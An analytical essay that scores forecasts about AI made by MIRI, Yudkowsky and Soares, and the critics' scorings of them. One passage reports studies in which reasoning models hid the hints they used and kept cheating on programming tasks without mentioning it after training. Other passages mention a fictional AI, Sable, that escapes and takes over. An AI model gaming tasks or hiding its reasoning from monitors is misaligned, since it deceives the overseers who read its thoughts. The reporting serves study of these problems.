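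The institute was more hopeful about a research program that it started in 2017 and described in 2018. Engineers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce the network's errors. Nobody designs the resulting network, so it is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method for building AI that people could understand and direct from the start. It kept the details secret in case they helped others build dangerous AI sooner.

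In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually make it possible to attack every basic problem in aligning AI. He also thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time to help whoever builds AGI.

Two years later, with the program nearly over, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, picked too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the institute had made less concrete progress than it expected.

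This is a miss, though not a clear-cut one, because "soon" has no date and a few people kept working. MIRI's leaders were too optimistic about the approach to alignment they knew best, although critics usually accuse MIRI of too much pessimism. The failure slightly supports their larger claim that alignment is very hard, but a group that fully believed that claim in 2018 would have expected its own program to fail too. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, defended what was probably the same project, dating it to 2020 and 2021. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. A long shot can be worth trying, so this is a reasonable defense of the decision, but it doesn't defend the forecast.

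The 2020 post includes a smaller forecast by Malo Bourgon, then the chief operating officer, that MIRI would spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million that year. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million, largely because it moved staff out of the city during the pandemic.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

The 2020 post also said that MIRI's next research was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. By mid-2021, however, MIRI was privately trying to train an ordinary language model to write out its thoughts, and many alignment researchers outside MIRI were hoping for AI with readable thoughts. The private work went slowly, so MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project that November and offered $1.2 million for the training data.

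The data would come from text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Authors would play the dungeon master and write down their thoughts before each reply, such as what each character knew or where the tension in the plot lay. MIRI wanted about a hundred adventures of a thousand steps each, or some 30 million words. It would train a model like GPT-3 in two parts, one to produce the next thought and the other to turn thoughts into story. If the method worked, a reader could tell from the thoughts where the story was going and change it by editing them.

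MIRI hypothesized that this would make language models easier to understand, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal". Soares had little hope that readable thoughts would solve alignment and warned that GPT-3 might be unable to use the data at all. By January 2022 one team had written 266 acceptable steps. MIRI closed the project in May 2024. Harlan (2024) recalled in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that the project had seemed "relatively promising", though a long shot.

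Four months later, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. MIRI was right about the central idea but wrong about most of the details.

| | Visible Thoughts Project | Reasoning models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the thoughts come from | Paid authors write examples | The model writes its own, and training strengthens those that lead to correct answers |
| Main tasks | Interactive stories | Mathematics, programming and science |
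| Gain in ability | "Relatively modest", if any | Very large |
| Main purpose | To let people see and steer the model's thinking | Better answers, though companies also read the thoughts to catch bad behavior |

The project's method turned out to be unnecessary. In 2022 Google researchers put eight worked examples before each question in a test of school mathematics, and their model PaLM's score rose from 18% to 57%. Eight examples achieved what MIRI thought might take twenty years of authors' time, although in an easier subject than storytelling. The researchers found that only very large models benefited, which fits MIRI's guess that the method would need a model at least as good as GPT-3.

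MIRI deserves some credit for taking the gain in ability seriously enough to try the work in secret first. But its announcement mentioned that others were publishing related results, and within days another Google team described models that did better at arithmetic and at running computer programs when they wrote out the intermediate steps. MIRI also never predicted that such training would drive the next stage of AI progress, and it would hardly have advertised the idea with a million-dollar prize if it had expected that.

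MIRI cared more about whether written thoughts show what a model is really doing, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in their written thoughts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time. The same year, OpenAI found plans to cheat on programming tasks in a model's written thoughts. When researchers trained the model not to write such thoughts, it often kept cheating without mentioning it.

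Soares had described a very similar case in his review of Carlsmith. He imagined a company finding that its AI was planning to kill everyone and retraining it until the plans were no longer visible, despite critics' warnings that this would only hide them. Although the misbehavior in OpenAI's experiment was much less serious, the result supports his view of what such training does. But unlike the company he imagined, OpenAI published the result and advised other developers not to train their models this way.

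### Easy and hard calls in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI announced as a warning for the widest possible audience, came out in September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. They consider it a fairly easy call that if physics allows something and people want it, somebody will eventually do it. Some people foresaw aircraft, nuclear weapons and trips to the Moon in this way while others scoffed. Predicting when is much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they consider the date and the exact course of events hard calls.

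The distinction is sound in principle. Anyone can predict that a good chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. But the authors decide which calls are easy, and their examples are predictions that came true. Fusion power plants would also count as an easy call, and people have been waiting for them since the 1950s. A prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be refuted by that wait or by any other evidence.

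Events up to December 2026 can test very little of the book:

- Companies do not understand how their AI systems work inside. This is still largely true, but it described the world of 2025 more than it forecast anything.
- Training gives AI aims that nobody chose. Models that cheat on programming tasks are examples of this, but they don't show that a superintelligence would have aims that are deadly to people.
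- A superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Nobody has built one, so the claim is untested. If someone builds one with very different methods, the claim will not apply.

The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and takes over. The book presents this as one way things could go, so the story's details are hard calls and should not be scored as predictions.

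Soares made a more definite forecast in October 2026, when he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%. If people are still alive at the October 2036 deadline, his log score on that forecast will be at least one bit worse than that of anyone who was certain of survival.

### UFOs and cryptocurrency

Yudkowsky's largest known bet is about UFOs. In July 2023 the LessWrong user RatsWrongAboutUAP offered to bet that some UFO sightings have an extraordinary explanation. Yudkowsky put up $150,000 against the user's $1,000. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), he says he loses if anyone reveals within five years that past sightings had a "worldview-shattering origin". He argued that aliens able to cross interstellar space and stay hidden could watch us with robots the size of bacteria and would not need large visible craft.

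At those odds, he should expect a profit only if he puts the chance below about 0.7%. We can infer far more about his beliefs from this bet than from the Caplan bet, because interest hardly affects this one. If he wins in 2028, he will still earn almost no credit, since most people agree with him. In *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson puts the chance that UFOs are aliens above 1% and reports that the median answer in his polls was about a thousand times lower.

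The bet counters the charge that Yudkowsky avoids betting in general. He risked $150,000, 1,500 times what he stood to lose to Caplan, to win $1,000, and said that was as much as he cared to stake. He was willing because his view of alien technology firmly rules something out within five years, whereas his view of AI, as Christiano found, rules out much less before the end of the world.

In the 2021 talks he said he had once suspected that Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, ought to have a "significantly larger market cap", and that he had acted on this. The prediction can't be scored because he gave no date or price, and he had become less sure of it by then. The terms of the UFO bet are much more precise. They exclude anything first seen after 19 July 2023, in case a secret AI project starts producing UFOs.

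## How critics and defenders have scored the record

Unlike his UFO bet, very few of Yudkowsky's statements about AI come with terms for deciding whether he was right, so people who want to judge them have had to invent their own ways of scoring. The assessments that shaped the argument date from 2022 and 2023 and deal almost entirely with Yudkowsky rather than his colleagues.

### "Claimed" or "implied"

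In May 2022 Jotto999, a Metaculus forecaster, wrote an essay objecting to Yudkowsky's mockery of the site's users after the Gato announcement. The essay drew on a few tweets and comments but did not try to score them, because Jotto999's complaint was that nobody could. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a market commentator who keeps warning of trouble, says that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever share prices fall. Jotto999 argued that if Yudkowsky thought Metaculus had the wrong date, he could have set the sliders on the question page to his own range of dates and posted a screenshot.

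The essay originally said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" several times to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo thought this was unfair. He would have scoffed if Yudkowsky had claimed a better record than Metaculus, but Yudkowsky did not claim that in the quoted tweets. As Kokotajlo understood him, Yudkowsky thinks he reasons better about AI than most Metaculus users do, and someone can think that while having almost no record. Kokotajlo believed the same of himself, but added that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them. Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied".

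The new word may be too weak. Yudkowsky said in a 2021 comment that he had come off better than Hanson, and added that Christiano could "start producing a track record like this". So he was claiming a good record of some kind, though it consisted of his own judgments about old arguments.

In his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky mainly claimed credit for foreseeing that the Metaculus date would move again, though that prediction deserved very little credit. Bensinger offered a better defense, arguing that Yudkowsky had called one Metaculus estimate wrong and had not claimed to beat the site on arbitrary questions. A physicist can reasonably think a physics forecast is mistaken without first winning a forecasting tournament. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky deserved little public credit, because he had never said how far off the date was. But Yudkowsky had put his median "well before 2050", and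 Bensinger counted Metaculus's later move from 2052 to 2035 as a small point in his favor.

Christiano thought Bensinger was understating what Yudkowsky had said. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that people who accept arguments like Christiano's are surprised by events, and had called a rival way of forecasting AI "the trick that never works". Christiano took Yudkowsky to be claiming a better forecasting record and using it to dismiss other people's arguments. If Yudkowsky was doing that, it is fair to ask him for the record.

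A public registry of bets listed two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds. In the other he stood to win 20 times what he risked, so losing it is weak evidence about his judgment. One reader defended his silence on dates, arguing that a safety researcher gains nothing from a correct forecast of doom, while opponents will use a wrong one to call the researcher a crank. Another replied that Yudkowsky's name is already associated with AI doom, so being vague about dates does not protect him from being called a crank. David Manheim, who reviewed the essay later, agreed with its main point but thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, because few people in that community have a substantial forecasting record.

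### Garfinkel's six examples

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* a month later. That April, Yudkowsky had written an essay that treated extinction as virtually certain. Garfinkel, who put the risk this century in the low-to-middle single digits of percent, worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's view because of who he was. He gave six examples meant to show that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed".

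| Example | Date | Have events settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology will probably arrive by 2010 and by default destroy humanity | 1999 | Yes; the date was wrong |
| His institute's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Yes; wrong |
| A small team with little computing power could build an AI that suddenly overtakes the world | 2008 | Not formally, but the evidence so far is against it |
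| The early arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | Early 2010s | No; this is a judgment about arguments |
| "Coherence arguments" tell us how advanced AI will behave | 2016 | No |
| Yudkowsky has not acknowledged his mixed record | Up to 2022 | Not a forecast |

Only the last two examples date from 2016 or later, and neither is a forecast that events have settled. The 2016 example concerns coherence arguments, which conclude that a capable AI would avoid losses caused by inconsistent preferences and so act as if it were consistently pursuing some goal. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a little for each swap, can trade in a circle and end up with the same fruit and less money. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and others objected that almost any behavior can be described as consistent pursuit of something,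 so the argument predicts very little.

Garfinkel put about a 50% chance on eventually wanting to correct something in his essay. He later did, writing that he would add caveats to the coherence example or leave it out.

He said that he had picked unfavorable examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought such selection was usually bad practice, but hoped it was fair when its subject already commands great respect and often points to his own successes. A reader of the essay's LessWrong link-post asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading.

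A few clear failures are enough to show that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, however Garfinkel found them. The selection matters more for Garfinkel's other conclusion, that Yudkowsky tends to be dramatic and overconfident, because that depends on how many other predictions Yudkowsky made. Five bad predictions out of six would show a strong tendency, but five out of sixty would be better than most people's record.

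One of the examples also sounds more extreme in Garfinkel's summary than in the original. His main text says Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10²⁰) in little more than a week. A footnote quotes the exchange, in which Hanson suggested the figure and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps for the very end of the process. Yudkowsky expected some years of development first, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and further gains after that. This is still an extreme forecast, as Garfinkel said.

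### The objections to Garfinkel

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that half the examples were more than fifteen years old. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and his website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The passage that gave 2008 or 2010 for the institute's AI also called the date "only a guess". Another commenter replied that people can disown an opinion, but a bad prediction stays on their record. Habryka answered that it still matters whether someone has learned from the mistake.

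Garfinkel looked for a statement of what Yudkowsky had learned from his early forecasts and found none. Habryka pointed to a dialogue Yudkowsky published in late 2021, which mocks his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and runaway AI in 2020. Yudkowsky had also admitted in 2017 to losing money on AlphaGo. He does acknowledge mistakes, but mocking his teenage self does not explain why his present forecast of doom should be more reliable than the one he made in 1999.

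Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky, thought Yudkowsky was often overconfident but also one of the best thinkers on a very hard subject, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most other researchers have no embarrassing predictions because they never made any large claims. He thought people should use Yudkowsky's record to decide which ideas deserve attention, but need not adopt his probabilities.

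Shah replied that the probabilities matter to anyone making decisions. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at around 99.99%. If that estimate is right, work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity helps only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't do so first. With a 95% chance of doom, the work keeps a twentieth of its value, and with a 50% chance, half. Someone dividing money between AI and pandemics therefore needs to know whether Yudkowsky is overconfident, even if they admire his originality.

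Bensinger saw a double standard in how people received the essay. Jotto999 had refused to count Yudkowsky's success in an old debate as a track record, but then publicized Garfinkel's collection of failures, which was also unscored. Jotto999 agreed that the collection was not a track record, but thought that when someone suggests they have been anticipating events well, others may point out statements that look wrong. That is a reasonable rebuttal, but it does not make the failures a measure of Yudkowsky's accuracy.

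### Scoring the 2008 debate by surprise

A critic can avoid cherry-picking by scoring everything in one document. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023) does this with the collected debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, some 700 pages written between 2008 and 2013. ("FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI rapidly becoming far smarter than anything else.) 1a3orn looked for points on which the two disagreed and strong evidence had since emerged. For each point, 1a3orn asked whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or to someone who believed Hanson.

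Yudkowsky's clearest win concerns Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson thought AI learned slowly mainly because it lacked knowledge, so he admired Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed testing an AI by replacing all its English words with random strings and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc could do little beyond counting and simple logic. Modern language models far surpass Cyc without using it, which would have very much surprised anyone who had believed Hanson.

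Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about computing power. Yudkowsky thought better algorithms mattered much more, and estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Hanson expected future AI to depend on vast amounts of computing power and knowledge. The modern boom in neural networks dates from 2012, when researchers trained an image-recognition program on graphics chips so they could make it much larger. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase.

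Yudkowsky later said that AI needs so much computing power only because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". That could be true. His estimate was about what is possible, so the lack of such a program doesn't refute it. But he also expected people to reach advanced AI mainly through new insights, and he was wrong about that for the following decade.

| Yudkowsky's position | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
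|---|---|
| Cyc is a dead end | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improving one AI will do little for others | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| With the right design, AI needs little of humanity's accumulated knowledge | Unclear |
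| Simple designs will work across many kinds of task | Unclear; he may not have predicted it |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did slightly better. A score of 3–2 is the narrowest possible on five points, and if each point were a coin flip, one side or the other would win 3–2 about 62% of the time. The points also aren't independent. 1a3orn describes the dispute over sharing improvements as mirroring the one over sharing what AIs have learned, and counting the two as one point makes the score 2–2.

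Readers also disputed the call on sharing knowledge. 1a3orn had noted that programmers can adapt a language model to handle pictures, and can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their weights. One reader replied that companies mostly retrain from scratch and reuse almost nothing, as Yudkowsky would have expected. If the reader is right, the score becomes 3–2 in Yudkowsky's favor. However, later evidence favors Hanson. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its own reasoning model, and they became much better at mathematics. But the knowledge passed only through written answers, so Yudkowsky could still say that the models don't share an internal language.

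### Christiano's division of the same debate

Christiano had judged the debate a year earlier, in the comments under Jotto999's essay, and slightly favored Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how much to expect from AI, and had looked unusually good in expecting general methods to beat task-specific engineering. He considered Hanson's view of timing especially bad.

Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from the answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how machines make analogies, had said 5%, and at that rate covering the full distance would take 400 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she works on, such as saying what *z* changes to if *a* changes to *ab*. The model got nine right.

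Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked bad on a claim at least as important as those. The debate was about whether a small group could build an AI that rapidly took over the world, and Yudkowsky had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". By 2022, companies were spending billions of dollars on AI, and Christiano thought the idea of nine people taking over the world looked, if anything, crazier than it had in 2008. The question was now whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly become as large as the whole economy.

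Habryka defended the small team, noting that OpenAI itself had been small when it overtook much larger laboratories. Christiano agreed that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but said that it was nowhere near taking over the world and that later projects were bigger. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Zack Davis, another LessWrong user, counted about 290 names on its list of contributors. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view but still expected many small groups to stay within a year of the leaders.

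The gap in money has grown much wider since then. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, and Anthropic alone had reached around $65 billion by September (Todd). Small teams can still find important ideas, as the three people who began OpenAI's olympiad project did, but those three worked inside a rich company and used its models and computers. The companies also sell AI coding tools to everybody, which is closer to Hanson's picture of an economy improving together than to a secret project racing ahead alone.

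The claim is still open, because a small group could still discover a far cheaper method or use AI to do the work of thousands of people. Habryka also argued that an AI wouldn't need to outgrow the economy to win, since it could kill nearly everyone with a cheap biological weapon. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had specifically described an AI that out-researches and out-produces the rest of the world. A scorer has to judge the claim by that description, even if a biological attack is the more realistic danger.

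Christiano and 1a3orn agree on most of the individual points, but Christiano preferred Yudkowsky's overall 2008 view to Hanson's, while 1a3orn slightly preferred Hanson's. Christiano gave Yudkowsky substantial credit for his general expectations of AI, whereas 1a3orn scored specific disagreements and noted that both Yudkowsky and Hanson had expected machine intelligence to be extremely important.

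### Compared with other forecasters

Hanson is only one opponent, and his view of the timing made him easy to beat. Kokotajlo, who defended Yudkowsky on several points, conceded that earlier forecasters who worked from the brain's computing power did "much better than Yudkowsky". During the debate, Yudkowsky had dismissed this approach as used by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two of the best-known forecasters to take it.

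Most AI researchers have done badly as well. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, in which the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI settled one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even the lower of Yudkowsky's two 2021 forecasts of that proof, 40%, looks much better. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI's progress in mathematics clearly surprised him less than it surprised most AI researchers.

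Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. He also counts the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped write, among the most accurate forecasts, as events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. Todd could compare these predictions with events because they included dates or amounts. Yudkowsky mostly gave neither, and Todd does not score him.

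However, forecasters who expected more than everyone else were sometimes wrong, and *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that went too far. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the collection marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one of them, by proving the Riemann hypothesis, within a year after his deadline. He therefore has a miss with a Brier score of 0.36, but he was much closer to the truth than the researchers who said 2054. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and it didn't. Yudkowsky avoided such misses by naming no year, but this also ruled out a clear success.

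The Effective Altruism Forum post *situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a more definite set of predictions, from a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, forecast AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Someone could do the same for Yudkowsky's small-team claim by specifying now how few people and how little computing power would prove him right.

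### Is being less surprised the same as forecasting well?

In principle, comparing how surprised two people were by an outcome and scoring their forecasts both measure the ratio between the probabilities they gave it. That ratio exists even if neither of them wrote the probabilities down.

Somebody has to supply those numbers after seeing the result, and readers who already prefer Yudkowsky or Hanson will tend to pick numbers that favor their side. If a fair reader could take Yudkowsky's view to imply anything from 30 to 60%, and Hanson's anything from 20 to 40%, the ratio could range from 3, which favors Yudkowsky, to 0.75, which favors Hanson. Davis thought language models had clearly refuted Hanson on Cyc, but still warned that explaining why your view is "less surprised" by events is not much harder than defending the view in the first place.

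Some predictions are also hard to score because they are recalled from memory, with no dated forecast to check. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex" and design cars anyway, as a hint that one general system can do many jobs. He thought GPT-3 had borne him out even more strongly than he had argued. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky had made a related one, that an AI able to replace a human biologist would also be able to learn many other jobs. That argument is about how broad an AI's abilities would be, and doesn't predict that a simple network would have them. He may have made the argument about cars somewhere else.

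Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo Zero as proof that AI can do without human knowledge. 1a3orn answered that GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and that later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 also needed human examples. 1a3orn was right about the StarCraft program but wrong about OpenAI's Dota program, which learned by playing against itself. The correction slightly favors Yudkowsky, but nobody can say by how much, because neither he nor Hanson had said which programs would count.

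There is also a good case for judging whole views. One of Jotto999's readers imagined someone in 1970 predicting that future progress would be in computers, not rockets. That person was obviously right and deserves credit, yet any single test could fail to show it. Jotto999 replied that the person could have asked a set of questions at the time, such as how many people would own a computer and how many would have flown in a rocket, or how fast the cost of computing would fall compared with the cost of lifting cargo into space. Together these questions come close to capturing the prediction, though no single one does. Yudkowsky and Hanson could have done the same in 2008 by asking how many people, how much computing power and how much human data would be behind the best AI systems.

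Bensinger doubts that such scores would tell us much. He guessed that a hundred forecasts of AI test results from each influential person in the field would supply only 1 to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason about AGI. He would change his mind if somebody predicted progress in machine learning very accurately for years. He said someone else may have an insight that makes this possible, but he was fairly sure that he and Yudkowsky do not. Jotto999 replied to arguments of this kind that if anybody is good at thirty-year questions about AI, it is more likely to be someone who is well calibrated on three-year questions than someone who is not, though both groups might be hopeless.

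How far such skill carries over is still unknown. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions with clear answers, and that researchers need to find out how quickly the systems' accuracy falls on other kinds of questions. The first kind he lists is the conditional forecast, which is the form of MIRI's main claim about superintelligence.
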